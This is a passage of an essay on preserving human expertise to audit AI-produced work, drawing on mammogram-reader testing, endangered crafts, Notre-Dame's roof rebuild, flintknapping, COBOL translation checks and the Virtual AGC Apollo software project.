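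Simulators have mainly helped surgeons learn the new method, keyhole surgery. All six surgical studies in the 2011 review trained keyhole skills such as steering the camera, stitching inside the body and removing a gallbladder, and none trained open surgery. This makes sense for hospitals, which need staff for the operations they do, but the review's impressive results provide no evidence on whether simulators can make up for the lost open cases. An open operation also involves many more decisions than inserting a catheter, and bleeding and scar tissue are hard to simulate.

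Kidney medicine shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its specialists have traditionally learned to insert temporary dialysis catheters, and *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* asks whether they still should. In a 2012 survey, a third of Canadian trainees felt they were not competent to do it. Two studies using simulator tests suggest that even more lacked the skill. Only 17% of traditionally trained graduates passed in one study, and none of 17 trainees passed in the other, although most had inserted these catheters before. The paper notes that a simulator course of a few hours can bring people up to standard.

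So a profession can preserve skill in a procedure that is becoming rare with a few hours of training, if the procedure is short and trainees are required to learn it. The requirement is much of the reason the skill survives, as it was for celestial navigation at the Merchant Marine Academy. Without it, trainees have little reason to spend even those few hours.

### Mammogram readers and tests with known answers

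Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is closer to auditing than any of these procedures because the reader only has to decide whether something is wrong. The UK's national screening programme checks its readers with the PERFORMS scheme (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). For each round, experienced radiologists choose difficult mammograms from 60 women. Readers examine them at their usual workstations, mark anything suspicious and rate it from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant). The organisers know the right answers from biopsies, or from follow-up three years later that found no cancer.

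The scheme therefore scores readers' verdicts against ground truth and counts both false alarms and missed cancers. Anyone claiming to be able to audit AI would need to pass the same kind of test. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared readers' test scores with their ordinary work. Readers with unusually poor PERFORMS results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for other readers. A larger share of the women they called back for further tests also turned out not to have cancer. The gap is modest, but it shows that a test of 60 cases can identify people who do worse in practice. An Australian study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, found that such tests can also predict how readers' detection will develop.

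England has copied the idea for lung cancer screening. According to *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, all radiologists in that programme must take a yearly test called PERFECTS, which compares them with their peers and suggests what to improve. If someone scores somewhat below average, the organisers monitor them in the next round. Those who score far below average may have to resit the test and discuss their work with a responsible radiologist. A community of AI auditors could adopt this system almost unchanged, with seeded errors in place of tumours.

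Tsim and colleagues describe medical students who overrated themselves, as well as 80 student teams that diagnosed simulated patients. The teams were right 23% to 74% of the time but reported confidence of 71% to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap but did not close it. Amateurs who practise together might correct some of each other's overconfidence, but they would still need somebody to mark their answers.

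PERFORMS has also compared its readers with AI. In 2023 a commercial system performed about as well as 552 readers on two rounds of the test. It found 91% of the cancers to their 90%, and correctly cleared 77% of the other breasts to their 76%, according to RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023). Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, then used ten rounds and 1,258 readers, and this time the AI was ahead:

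| | Average reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts with cancer that were flagged | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Breasts without cancer that were correctly cleared | 79.2% | 87.4% |
| Cancers flagged in the right place, with the AI set to match readers' false-alarm rate | 83.2% | 90.9% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the first row. Lunit, which makes the AI, funded the study but had no part in producing it. Readers were at a disadvantage because they could not see each woman's earlier mammograms, which they would see in a clinic.

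These readers are highly trained, must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year and take regular tests, so they meet almost every condition for a practice community. The AI still outperformed the average reader. Maintaining people's skills does not guarantee that they will be better than the AI they are checking. When they are not, their value depends on whether they catch errors that it misses.

The study's evidence on that is not very encouraging. The AI failed to locate 13 of the 328 cancers. Readers missed about 17% of all the cancers on average, but about 63% of readers missed the typical cancer among those 13. Many of the same cancers seem to be difficult for both people and AI, although neither had access to the other's answers. Even so, a panel of several readers might catch many of the 13, since more than a third of readers caught the typical one.

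People could sometimes tell that the AI was right for the wrong reason. In one case it flagged a breast with cancer, but gave its highest score to a spot behind the nipple that almost no reader considered suspicious. It also marked the real cancer, which only 9% of readers missed, but with a score too low to count. A reviewer who saw only the AI's verdict would have agreed with it. Checking the location it scored highest could have spared the patient an unnecessary biopsy. This is a good reason to test auditors on whether they can locate an error, as well as whether they reject faulty work.

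AI has since done well on ordinary screening cases too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but cleared slightly fewer healthy women. When the researchers tried it at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a case because the new images differed too much from the old ones. People caught this problem by monitoring the system's results, which takes different skills from reading mammograms. Yan Chen, who led the 2023 comparison, recommends ongoing monitoring of AI because its performance can drift, and suggests that tests such as PERFORMS could be a model.

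Readers may also behave differently in a test. About a quarter of the breasts in PERFORMS contain cancer, while screening finds it in fewer than one woman in 100. Taib and colleagues note that readers who know this may flag more cases than they normally would, which researchers call the *laboratory effect*. Readers also only have to concentrate for an hour or two in a test, but in a screening clinic, as in Bainbridge's control room, they have to stay alert when almost nothing is wrong. Chen and colleagues found a link between test results and real performance, which shows that the test measures something that matters, but to measure attention, an organisation would have to slip known cases into people's ordinary work.

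### What hospitals provide

Almost everyone in these studies was a doctor, nurse or midwife, or was training to become one. McGaghie and colleagues point out that medical schools select able and highly motivated people, which helps mastery learning succeed. One hopeful exception is a randomised trial in which patients with mechanical heart pumps and the relatives who cared for them learned to maintain the equipment better through mastery learning than through the usual teaching. They had varied educations and were not pursuing medical careers, but they were exceptionally motivated because poor maintenance can be fatal.

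Hospitals also pay for the training and can often justify the cost. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* lists two catheter programmes that saved an estimated $540,000 and $700,000 a year by preventing infections. In England, the body that insured hospitals against negligence claims gave maternity units a discount if they trained their staff. The Health Foundation thought the lack of this discount in Scotland helped explain why units there found it harder to release staff for training. A hobby club doesn't save money when its members prevent errors, but the companies or public bodies that rely on AI work would, so they are the obvious ones to pay.

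Finally, the tests depend on real medical work. PERFORMS gets its images from British screening centres and its answers from biopsies and follow-up. Both would still exist if AI read every mammogram, so amateurs or retired radiologists could in principle keep practising on new cases. But the AI would then decide which women were called back, and a cancer it missed would enter the answer key only if it later caused symptoms or appeared on another scan. Auditors of contracts or software would find this harder, because they have no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether a clause or a safeguard is missing, so someone who already had the expertise would have to plant the errors and write the answers.

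## Revived and endangered crafts

Hospitals pay for practice because they still need the skill, but many traditional crafts lost their customers to factories and imports. These crafts show what happens to a skill when its market disappears. A few enthusiasts can often keep practicing it for decades and teach it again if demand returns. There is less evidence that they maintain the old standard or can judge work they did not do.

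### How the Red List classifies crafts

The charity Heritage Crafts ranks British crafts by how likely they are to survive into the next generation. Its Red List of Endangered Crafts, first published in 2017, adapts the system that conservationists use for endangered species. A heritage craft must depend on hand skill and an understanding of traditional materials and techniques, and at least two successive generations must have practised it. Heritage Crafts' *Categories of risk* defines the categories and names the extinct crafts, and Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* gives the other totals for 2025:

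| Category | Meaning | Crafts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct in the UK | People in the UK stopped practising it within the past generation | 5 |
| Critically endangered | There is a serious risk that people will stop, for example because nobody is passing on the skill | 72 |
| Endangered | Enough people remain to teach the next generation, but its future is in serious doubt | 93 |
| Currently viable | Enough people remain to teach the next generation | 115 |
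| Total assessed | | 285 |

The extinct crafts are gold beating, blowing sheet glass by mouth, and making hand-stitched cricket balls, lacrosse sticks, and moulds and deckles, the frames in which papermakers form a sheet.

*The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017) sets no fixed thresholds for its categories, but explains that a craft with fewer than five practitioners is probably critically endangered and one with more than 100 is probably viable. The classification also depends on practitioners' ages, the training on offer and practitioners' own views of their craft's prospects. It doesn't include a test of skill, so a craft can be listed as viable even if its standards have fallen.

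The number of crafts at risk rose from 146 in 2023 to 165 in 2025, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). But the 2025 assessment also covered more crafts, so the share at risk rose only from 56% to 58%.

Heritage Crafts says rising costs, a lack of structured training and market pressure endanger crafts. These problems reinforce each other because most craftspeople work for themselves and lose time and income when they take on a trainee. Crafts also depend on other crafts. Carpenter (2019), in *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts*, reported that fewer than 20 people in the UK made watches for a living. They could rarely make a watch entirely from British parts because no British business still produced the springs or jewels. AI auditors could have a similar problem if nobody maintained the tools, textbooks and test cases they practised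 with.

### Riddle making

A riddle is a coarse sieve. Its maker steams a strip of wood, bends it into a hoop, and weaves a wire mesh across it. Gardeners use riddles to take stones out of soil, and fishermen use them to sort cockles.

By 2010 Mike Turnock was the last person in the UK making sieves and riddles. That April, Robin Wood reported in a blog post, *a traditional craft saved for the future* (2010), that Turnock had begun training a successor, Damien Bramhall, a lorry driver who had watched him at work as a child. Wood wrote that Turnock hoped to hand over the business that August, though neither man would earn much in the meantime. The handover evidently did not secure the craft, which the first Red List declared extinct in 2017.

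The listing prompted the revival. Steve Overthrow, a former car mechanic and amateur woodturner, read about it and lost his job a week later. Gardens Illustrated's *Sieves and riddles* describes how he taught himself by trial and error, making his own tools and steaming the wood in a plywood box attached to a wallpaper stripper. After Turnock's sister saw a post online about Overthrow's sieves, Turnock, who had retired, taught him about the grades of wire and showed him how to make a tool for tightening the mesh. Colin Davies, a cockle fisherman in Swansea, also took up the craft after a television programme covered it. In 2019 Heritage Crafts moved riddle making from extinct to critically endangered.

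If Turnock had died first, Overthrow could probably still have made a usable sieve, because old ones survive to copy and basket makers still steam-bend wood. But in Homo Faber's *Steve Overthrow*, he says that Turnock told him things he couldn't have researched because the information existed nowhere else. He would have had to rediscover them, with no experienced maker to tell him whether his sieves were as good as the old ones.

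Ron MacDonald, the last British maker of papermaking moulds and deckles, died in November 2017. His main student lives in Belgium, so Carpenter listed the craft as extinct in the UK, although papermakers still wanted good moulds. A British beginner could still learn from that student, so the knowledge survives, but it now depends on someone abroad.

These crafts depend partly on *tacit knowledge*, which a maker has but cannot fully write down. Carpenter argues that such skills are often too subtle to record in words or on film, so they survive only through continuous practice and one-to-one teaching. Riddle making supports this only in part, because Turnock could have listed the wire grades on paper, though apparently nobody had asked him to. How to tell whether a strip of wood will bend or break is harder to write down. Overthrow snapped more than 30 hoops trying to make his first riddle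 from unsuitable wood.

Any community that hopes to audit AI should therefore record what its experts can explain while they are still available. Old programming languages are already losing their experts as programmers retire. The community could collect examples of faulty work, each with an expert's explanation of what is wrong. But new members would still need to practise on unfamiliar cases with someone who can correct them, because a written account cannot teach them everything the expert notices.

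Riddle making's revival is also unusual. It was one of four crafts listed as extinct in 2017, and the other three were still extinct in 2025. Mould making and mouth-blown sheet glass have joined them, though a glassblower, Elliot Walker, is trying to revive sheet glass with the charity's support. People tell the story of riddle making because the craft came back, so it is weak evidence of the chances for other lost skills.

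### Rebuilding the roof of Notre-Dame

The fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019 destroyed an oak roof frame that dated mostly from the early 13th century. Medieval carpenters had *hewn* its beams by squaring freshly felled trunks with axes. According to CNRS News, they cut close to the surface of each trunk, kept its heart in the middle of the beam and followed its natural curves. Beams made this way hold their shape better than sawn ones. Hewing involves tacit knowledge, because every trunk is different and the carpenter has to follow its grain.

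The Art Newspaper's *Green wood, axes and oaks* (2024) recounts that hewing had almost disappeared in France, and that after the Notre-Dame fire many people doubted anyone could still rebuild the frame. One of two groups that had kept the technique going was Carpenters Without Borders (Charpentiers sans Frontières), which François Calame founded in 1992 after meeting carpenters who still worked in traditional ways. It brings together hundreds of professional woodworkers for projects in countries including France, Romania, China and the United States, where they practise methods that their ordinary jobs rarely require.

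The other group works at Guédelon in Burgundy, where builders have been constructing a new castle with 13th-century methods since 1997. Visitors' tickets fund the work, so Guédelon's carpenters are paid to hew timber all year even though nobody needs the building as a castle. They get far more practice than a weekend hobbyist could, but only because the public enjoys watching them. Ticket sales probably couldn't fund the review of payment code, because few people would want to watch it.

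In the summer of 2020, Carpenters Without Borders built a full-size copy of truss 7, one of the triangular frames that had held up the roof of Notre-Dame. That September they raised the three-ton truss by hand in front of the cathedral. General Jean-Louis Georgelin, who led the reconstruction, said it showed that restoring the cathedral to its original form was the right decision (Ganley, 2020, *Carpenters Restoring Notre Dame Face Challenge of Using Original Materials, Design*). In March 2021 a national commission voted unanimously to rebuild the medieval frames of the nave and choir as they had been (Handshouse Studio).

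The truss showed that a small team could still do the work with hand tools, but France had too few such carpenters for an entire roof. The nave and choir needed about 1,400 oaks (NPR, 2023), and two firms, Ateliers Desmonts and Ateliers Perrault, shared the job. Desmonts employed some members of Carpenters Without Borders and recruited others. In JLC's *Helping Rebuild Notre Dame*, an American member describes spending six months hewing oak for the firm in Normandy. Perrault had never hewn timber with axes, and one of its carpenters told ANF that they had to learn how. Trainers wrote a specification for the courses.

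It is unclear how many of the carpenters had learned to hew at Guédelon or with Carpenters Without Borders. Yogan, a carpenter, visited the workshop that made the frame for the choir and apse (*Photos of Reconstruction of Notre Dame Cathedral by Yogan*, 2023). The work used almost 800 trees and 60 newly forged axes. A sawmill cut two sides of each beam and carpenters hewed the other two, which took five months. The carpenters completed the whole roof frame by March 2024.

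This is the best evidence so far that a practice community can preserve a skill and return it to a profession. The enthusiasts kept hewing alive for 27 years with little commercial demand, then helped supply enough skilled people for a major project. But most of the newcomers were professional carpenters who already understood timber, joints and tools, and had to learn only one technique. If AI took over programming completely, the few remaining experts might have no working programmers to retrain.

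The carpenters also had advantages that auditors would often lack. The architect Rémi Fromont had studied the old frame in 2014, so they had a record to work from. Notre-Dame's fame attracted money and volunteers. The work could also wait, and the carpenters completed the frame almost five years after the fire. A company that discovered it could no longer check its payment software would have much less time.

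### A shrine rebuilt every twenty years

Every 20 years, carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan build new copies of its main buildings on adjacent plots, working mostly by hand with fresh cypress. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the 62nd in 2013. Craftspeople also remake the shrine's treasures each time, including textiles and swords, which gives work to several other trades.

People often explain the custom partly as a way of passing on skill. A carpenter can help as a beginner, do the main work 20 years later, and supervise 20 years after that. The custom is also meant as religious renewal, and thatched buildings with posts set directly in the ground need regular replacement anyway. Nobody knows for certain why the custom began. Unlike a training exercise, each rebuilding produces something the shrine will use, so the work has to meet a real standard.

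Civil wars stopped the rebuilding at Ise for more than 120 years in the 15th and 16th centuries, and historians doubt that the buildings have kept exactly their original form. Copying the previous building can pass on its mistakes. The carpenters also need other work between rebuildings, because nobody could stay skilled by practising once every 20 years.

An organisation that uses AI could borrow the idea on a shorter cycle. Each quarter it might ask its reviewers to write part of a real product by hand and then use it, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant manually during each shift. This would cost more than letting the AI do everything, and managers under pressure would be tempted to skip it. The shrine pays tens of billions of yen for a rebuilding because it values the ritual for its own sake, and few companies will value handwritten software that way.

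### Hobby flintknappers

Flintknappers shape stone tools by striking or pressing flakes off flint or similar stone. The prehistoric makers left no instructions, so modern knappers have had to work out many of their methods from the tools they left behind. One of the hardest tools to reproduce is the Folsom point, a spear tip that people in North America made more than 12,000 years ago. Its maker removed one long flake from each face, leaving a groove along most of its length, and a slight misjudgement in removing either flake breaks the point.

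Don Crabtree, a largely self-taught knapper from Idaho, experimented with Folsom points for decades and published an account of his methods in 1966. He compared the scars on his own points with those on ancient ones from a site in Colorado. He also helped show that prehistoric knappers could have heated some kinds of stone to make them easier to flake. Archaeologists took his work seriously, and he later taught many of them to knap.

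Flintknapping is the closest of these crafts to auditing. Archaeologists have to work out how somebody made a tool, and sometimes where they went wrong, from the finished tool and its waste flakes. Knappers can help because they know which marks each technique leaves and which mistakes are easy to make. This supports Osano's view that people who check work should also produce some. The craft's revival also shows that amateurs can recover expertise after everyone who had it has died, though it took Crabtree much of his life.

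Different stone-knapping techniques can leave similar marks. Modern knappers have made convincing Folsom points by several methods, so a successful copy shows that a method could have worked, but not that prehistoric people used it. Auditing a program written by an AI is easier in this respect, because whether the program is sound doesn't depend on how the AI came to write it.

A skilled knapper can also make objects with a known history, which researchers can use to test experts' judgement. In 1977 the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley examined stone tools that Mark Newcomer, an archaeologist and knapper, had made and used. Without being told how Newcomer had used them, Keeley usually identified which part of a tool he had used, and often what he had used it on. In 1986 Newcomer and two colleagues reported further blind tests, in which analysts did much worse at identifying the worked material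 from the polish it had left on the stone. These tests concerned how tools had been used, and the participants were specialists rather than hobbyists, but the most skilled members of an audit community could make test cases for the rest in the same way.

The same skill can be used to make fakes. In Victorian England the forger Edward Simpson, known as Flint Jack, sold imitation antiquities to collectors and museums. Today's hobbyists mostly make copies openly, but a dealer can resell an honest copy as ancient. In 1999 the archaeologists John Whittaker and Michael Stafford warned about the effects on collections and research. Some knappers now sign their work to prevent such resales. A community of auditors would face a similar risk, because anyone who learns which errors experts overlook can use that knowledge to get bad work past them. The community should keep some test cases private so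 that AI developers cannot train their systems on them.

### Standards without demanding buyers

Folsom points gave Crabtree an ancient standard to measure his work against, but many living crafts have no agreed standard. Craftspeople told Bertram that the only training in some crafts is a one- or two-day course in the basics, which may be taught by someone with little training. Students can't easily tell whether the teaching is good. If the teacher learned only modern shortcuts, the students learn those too and later teach them to others.

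Customers may not correct the decline either. Bertram reported that many can't tell good craftwork from bad, and that a professional-looking website can hide a maker's lack of skill. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody measured how far standards had fallen. The problem would be worse for AI auditing. A fisherman soon notices if a sieve lets the wrong cockles through, but a company that hires auditors because it can't judge the work itself may never find out what they missed. Without customers who can judge its work, the auditing community would need tests with known answers, like those for mammogram readers.

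Some skills also need more repetition than a hobby provides. A handmade sheet of paper is always slightly imperfect, and a good papermaker keeps the imperfections consistent from sheet to sheet. Carpenter says this ability comes from making paper repeatedly on a commercial scale. Amateurs can make beautiful individual sheets without it. Bertram similarly says that when most of a craft's practitioners are not professionals, they may practise less often, though their skill is not necessarily low.

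Teaching a craft to many students does not guarantee that any of them will be able to pass on all of it. By 2019 David Adrian Smith, a master of the ornate glass signs found in Victorian pubs, had taught more than 300 students from the UK, but none had learned all the techniques well enough to pass on the whole craft. In the past, specialists shared the work, so nobody had to learn all of it. Heritage Crafts now calls the craft "resurgent", but more people making signs does not necessarily mean that anyone else has mastered every technique. An audit community could likewise have many members and still depend on one person for its hardest cases.

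Lacemaking is the clearest example of a craft that amateurs have kept alive without a market. *The UK Heritage Crafts Association*, an article about the charity now called Heritage Crafts, says lacemaking would have died out if it had needed to pay its way, and that it now relies almost entirely on amateurs. But in 2025 the charity reclassified bobbin lace, which is made by twisting together threads wound on small bobbins, as endangered.

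## Old programming languages and the people who still read them

COBOL (common business-oriented language) dates from around 1960. Unlike lacemaking, it still has a market, because banks and governments run programs written in it, but it is losing the people who know it and few newcomers learn it. Researchers and companies are now using AI to translate the old programs into modern languages, and somebody has to check that each new program does what the old one did. Hobbyists could preserve knowledge of the language, but a checker also needs to know the particular system, and that knowledge is usually lost when the system's staff leave.

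### Why COBOL is still in use

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Information Technology* (2025) that 24 agencies named the 69 old systems they most needed to modernise. GAO judged 11 of them the most urgent, and eight of those use outdated languages. The Treasury's two run on COBOL and assembly language, and are 59 and 51 years old. GAO picked out the worst cases, so these figures don't show how common COBOL is overall. They are still better evidence than the often-repeated claim that COBOL handles $3 trillion of commerce a day, which Blain (2026), in *IRONPROOF*, traces to a Reuters report from 2017.

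Agencies keep old systems partly because replacing them is expensive and risky. In 2019, GAO listed ten systems that urgently needed modernising, and agencies had finished only three by February 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records system over concerns about planning, cost and delay. It began a fourth in 2017 and paused it in 2023 after complaints from clinicians and veterans.

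Agencies struggle to find people who know the old languages, and may have to pay them extra. Most universities stopped teaching COBOL decades ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch*. The extra pay has evidently not attracted enough newcomers, who would have to learn a language that many employers hope to stop using.

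### New Jersey's call for volunteers

The shortage became news in spring 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work. On 4 April, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's unemployment benefits ran on systems more than 40 years old. He expected later inquiries into "how the heck did we get here", The Register (2020) reported. Connecticut was already working with three other states to recruit COBOL programmers, who could charge $55 to $85 an hour. New Jersey was offering no pay, so it was probably hoping for retired programmers.

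COBOL was probably not the main problem. New Jersey's claims rose by 1,600% in one week, and more than 362,000 people applied within two weeks, according to bdpatoday (2020). A surge like that could overwhelm a system written in any language. AARP reported that Kansas, Connecticut and New Jersey all described old technology as one of several causes of their delays, and some agencies needed programmers who could make COBOL systems work better with the smartphones people were using to apply.

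A retired COBOL programmer could have read New Jersey's code. But to change it safely, they would first have had to learn how the state calculated benefits, where the system stored each claim and how it exchanged data with the website. The state's own staff were best placed to explain this, but they were already dealing with the emergency.

It is unclear how many volunteers New Jersey used. Later that spring, the state said that "updated IT programming" had sped up applications for 166,000 people, or 60% of claimants. The labor department did not immediately explain the update to NJBIZ (*Murphy*), so volunteers may have had nothing to do with it. The episode is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that volunteers can fill one.

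### A translation that looks right

Suppose a bank charges 1.25% interest a month on a balance of $1,235, which comes to exactly $15.4375. Its COBOL program multiplies the two numbers and stores the answer in a field with two decimal places. COBOL discards any extra digits unless the programmer asks for rounding, as Micro Focus' *The ROUNDED Phrase* explains, so the bank charges $15.43. An AI then translates the program into Python and rounds to the nearest cent, as many programmers would:

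| Version | Interest charged |
|---|---|
| Original COBOL | $15.43 |
| COBOL with the word ROUNDED added | $15.44 |
| Python, rounded to the nearest cent | $15.44 |

The translation looks right, arguably more so than the original. Testing might not reveal the difference either, because convenient balances such as $1,000 and $1,200 give the same interest in every version.

To see the error, a reviewer has to know that COBOL drops digits by default and look up the size of the field, which the programmer declared in another part of the program. This knowledge of the language isn't hard to learn. *Using ROUNDED*, a textbook lesson, teaches it by multiplying 0.3 by 0.6 and storing the answer in a field with one decimal place, where 0.18 becomes 0.1. A hobbyist could easily remember this for decades.

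The code does not show everything, however, so a reviewer also has to find out how this bank compiles its programs, or converts them into a form the computer can run. COBOL can also cut digits from the front of a number, so that a total of 105 becomes 05 in a two-digit field. For numbers stored in binary form, IBM lets each organisation choose whether this happens when it compiles the program. The version of the compiler can matter too. IBM once issued a fix because newer releases rounded certain intermediate results differently from an older one.

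The reviewer also has to know whether the bank meant to drop the fractions. If its contracts require rounding to the nearest cent, the old program has been undercharging customers for years, and a faithful translation would keep undercharging them. Someone who knows COBOL perfectly but has never seen the contracts couldn't tell which version was correct.

### Checking translations made by AI

Most of the recent research is about automating the checking. The simplest check is whether a program compiles. Dau, Tan and Yang (2026), in *COBOLAssist*, used AI to repair compilation errors in AI-written COBOL, which raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that compiled from 41.8% to 95.9%. However, a program that compiles can still contain errors, such as calculating interest incorrectly.

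*COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes a stricter check, used to select training data for a COBOL model. An AI translates a Java program into COBOL and then back into Java, and software compares the result with the original. The check can miss an error that the AI makes in both directions. For example, if the AI leaves the rounding instruction out of the COBOL, it may still add rounding when it translates back to Java.

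A better check is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with 319 COBOL programs that AI had translated into C. They treated the old programs' output as correct, so nobody had to work out the right answers. When a complicated input made a translation fail, their tool could reduce that input to the smallest one that still caused the failure, which made the fault easier to find.

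One COBOL program asks for two pieces of text and prints "foo" if they match. It also prints "foo" if the user enters nothing, because GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, automatically gives both the same starting value. C does not always do this, so a C translation that looks equivalent can behave differently when the input is empty.

Running both programs tests only the inputs that somebody tries. Blain gives the example of a tax program whose translation has "less than" where the original has "less than or equal to". Only three incomes expose the mistake. At one of them, $191,950, the translation computes a tax of $61,424 instead of $46,068. Blain's tool therefore uses a solver, software that searches for any input on which the two programs would differ. If the solver shows that there is none, the tool counts the translation as proved.

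In April 2026 Blain used the solver to check Claude Opus 4.7's translations of 94 COBOL programs written by other people. The solver confirmed errors in 30 translations and could not verify another 24. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

The checker made mistakes as well. The tool also produces its own translations, using fixed rules instead of AI. In August Blain took 49 programs whose translations the solver had proved correct and compared them with what a real COBOL compiler produced. The results differed for 24, mainly because the solver treated every number as having unlimited digits and so could not detect when COBOL cut digits off. A hobbyist who had done the textbook exercise would have known to look for this. Blain has a financial interest in the tool, which makes this unflattering result more credible.

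In 13 of the 49 cases, the solver had checked the right calculation, but the finished Python program called an empty function and never performed that calculation. Anyone who ran the program and looked at the answer could have noticed. Automated proof is valuable, but someone still has to check whether it covers the program people will use.

Real business systems are harder to check than these mostly short programs. Blain tried the tool on two sample business applications from Amazon and IBM, and it could handle only one of their 712 paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code). One of the main obstacles was CICS, IBM's software for processing transactions. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) reports that AI judges often lack the knowledge of CICS needed to assess translations reliably. Hobbyists who practise with a free compiler would probably lack it too.

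Organisations could avoid many AI errors by using a traditional translator that follows fixed rules. GnuCOBOL, which translates COBOL into C before compiling it, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard suite. But Entin and colleagues found that it turned one simple program into 283 lines of C, when a person would have needed about 20. Its output is hard to read, a serious drawback for anyone who must maintain or audit the program.

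People who know the business rules can help even if they don't know COBOL. *CoSTAR* (2026) describes using AI to summarise each section of an old program before translation, including the constraints the new program has to preserve. An experienced benefits clerk could compare such a summary with the rules they apply every day. But the clerk might overlook a rule the AI had left out, just as the AI reviewers in Litvak's experiment overlooked deleted information. The organisation would also have to ask for the clerk's help before they retired.

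### The Apollo volunteers

The Apollo Guidance Computer helped steer the spacecraft that took astronauts to the Moon. Its software is written in an assembly language made for that machine, and no employer has needed the language for about half a century. Ron Burkey, who writes software for aircraft devices, started the Virtual AGC project after watching the film *Apollo 13* because he thought it was a shame that nobody could operate the computer any more. He has never worked in the space programme, and once guessed, half joking, that about 100 people shared his interest. The project's volunteers have transcribed many of the original programs from printouts and written an emulator that runs them on ordinary computers.

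Burkey tells volunteers that they can transcribe a program without understanding its language, as long as they copy the printout exactly, misspellings included. The project then checks the code using *checksums*, numbers calculated from the contents of each block of the computer's memory. If a volunteer miscopies an instruction, the checksum will almost certainly differ from the original.

The programmers' comments, which explain the code to human readers, do not affect the checksums. After ordinary proofreading, the comments in each program typically still contain thousands of errors. Volunteers copied the code and the comments from the same pages, so the comments' higher error rate suggests that the accuracy of the code depends heavily on the automatic check.

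More expert members have reconstructed programs that the project has no printout of. Virtual AGC's *Luminary* describes how Mike Stewart recovered the version that flew in Apollo 10's lunar module. He started from an earlier version, used old memos to work out what had changed, and adapted a similar change from a later program. An engineering drawing listed the lost version's checksums, so he could confirm that his reconstruction almost certainly matched it, which was a clearer test than Don Crabtree ever had for his Folsom points.

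The volunteers have even corrected one of the original developers. James Kernan, who led the programming of the lunar module, remembered making two last-minute corrections to the Apollo 11 software, which would mean that revision 2 went to the Moon. Burkey believed him and wrote a version to match. But the surviving documents point to revision 1, and the project later found a report that Kernan had filed about what seems to be the same problem in an earlier version. Good records can therefore preserve some of what an organisation's staff know, sometimes more reliably than their memories do.

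### A bug that AI found in the Apollo code

In April 2026 the volunteers had a chance to audit AI-assisted work. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) described how JUXT, a British software consultancy, had used Claude to find a fault in the Apollo code. When the computer adjusted the gyroscopes that tracked which way the spacecraft was pointing, it set a lock to stop other routines from using them. If the crew clamped the gyroscopes during an adjustment, the routine ended without releasing the lock.

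*Say nothing to Houston* (disassociated, 2026) quotes the original article's claim that everyone had missed the bug for 57 years. The article also describes a hypothetical astronaut alone behind the Moon, unable to realign his spacecraft and with no warning of what was wrong.

Garner announced the finding on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (2026). Stewart replied about twelve hours later. He confirmed the bug was real but said the original developers had found it in testing before Apollo 14 flew and fixed it before Apollo 15. Garner's proposed fix was incomplete because it did not wake tasks waiting for the lock. The emergency Garner imagined could not have happened, since restarting the alignment program would have released the lock. In the rare cases where the lock stayed on, waiting tasks would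 have piled up until they set off an alarm. Garner thanked Stewart and corrected the article the next day.

Another reader examined the software JUXT had published to demonstrate the bug. Its final stage only printed the expected failure, without running the Apollo code. The reader used AI to write a version that did run it. Spotting the problem took ordinary programming skill and the patience to read the script, but little knowledge of Apollo.

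Most people in the discussion offered no such check. One asked whether anybody had verified the bug and admitted they lacked the expertise to do so, while another called the explanation of the failure "quite clear and compelling". Claude had found a real fault in the code, but the article made serious mistakes about the fault's history and consequences. To correct them, Stewart had to know the language, how the rest of the program behaved, and where to find the old fault reports.

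Hobbyists can learn a particular system, not just a programming language, at least in favourable conditions. The Apollo software no longer changes, and Virtual AGC has collected and published a large archive of original documents. A bank's software changes constantly, and the bank keeps its code and records private. Outsiders could become useful auditors of it only if the bank let them study the code, past faults and business rules. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have the code, which gives them a better starting point for judging AI-written contributions.

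### What a small community overlooks

Virtual AGC's own software shows how long errors can survive when a program has few users. In early 2025 a volunteer, Gavin Eadie, pointed out a misspelt label in a program that displays the data the spacecraft would have sent to Earth. This led Burkey to two much larger problems, which took about two months to fix. The program had been available for around twelve years, and nobody had complained before.

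Burkey also kept relying on an automatic check after it had stopped working. For years an outside company had tested every proposed change to the project's software by building the whole program from its source code, but it ended its free service without Burkey noticing. In June 2025 he found that he had accepted changes that prevented the software from building. He had reviewed them himself and missed the faults, confident that the automatic test would catch anything of that kind. Restoring the service would have cost at least $15 a month, and he decided against it because the project has no income.

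## Chess and Go after computers became stronger than people

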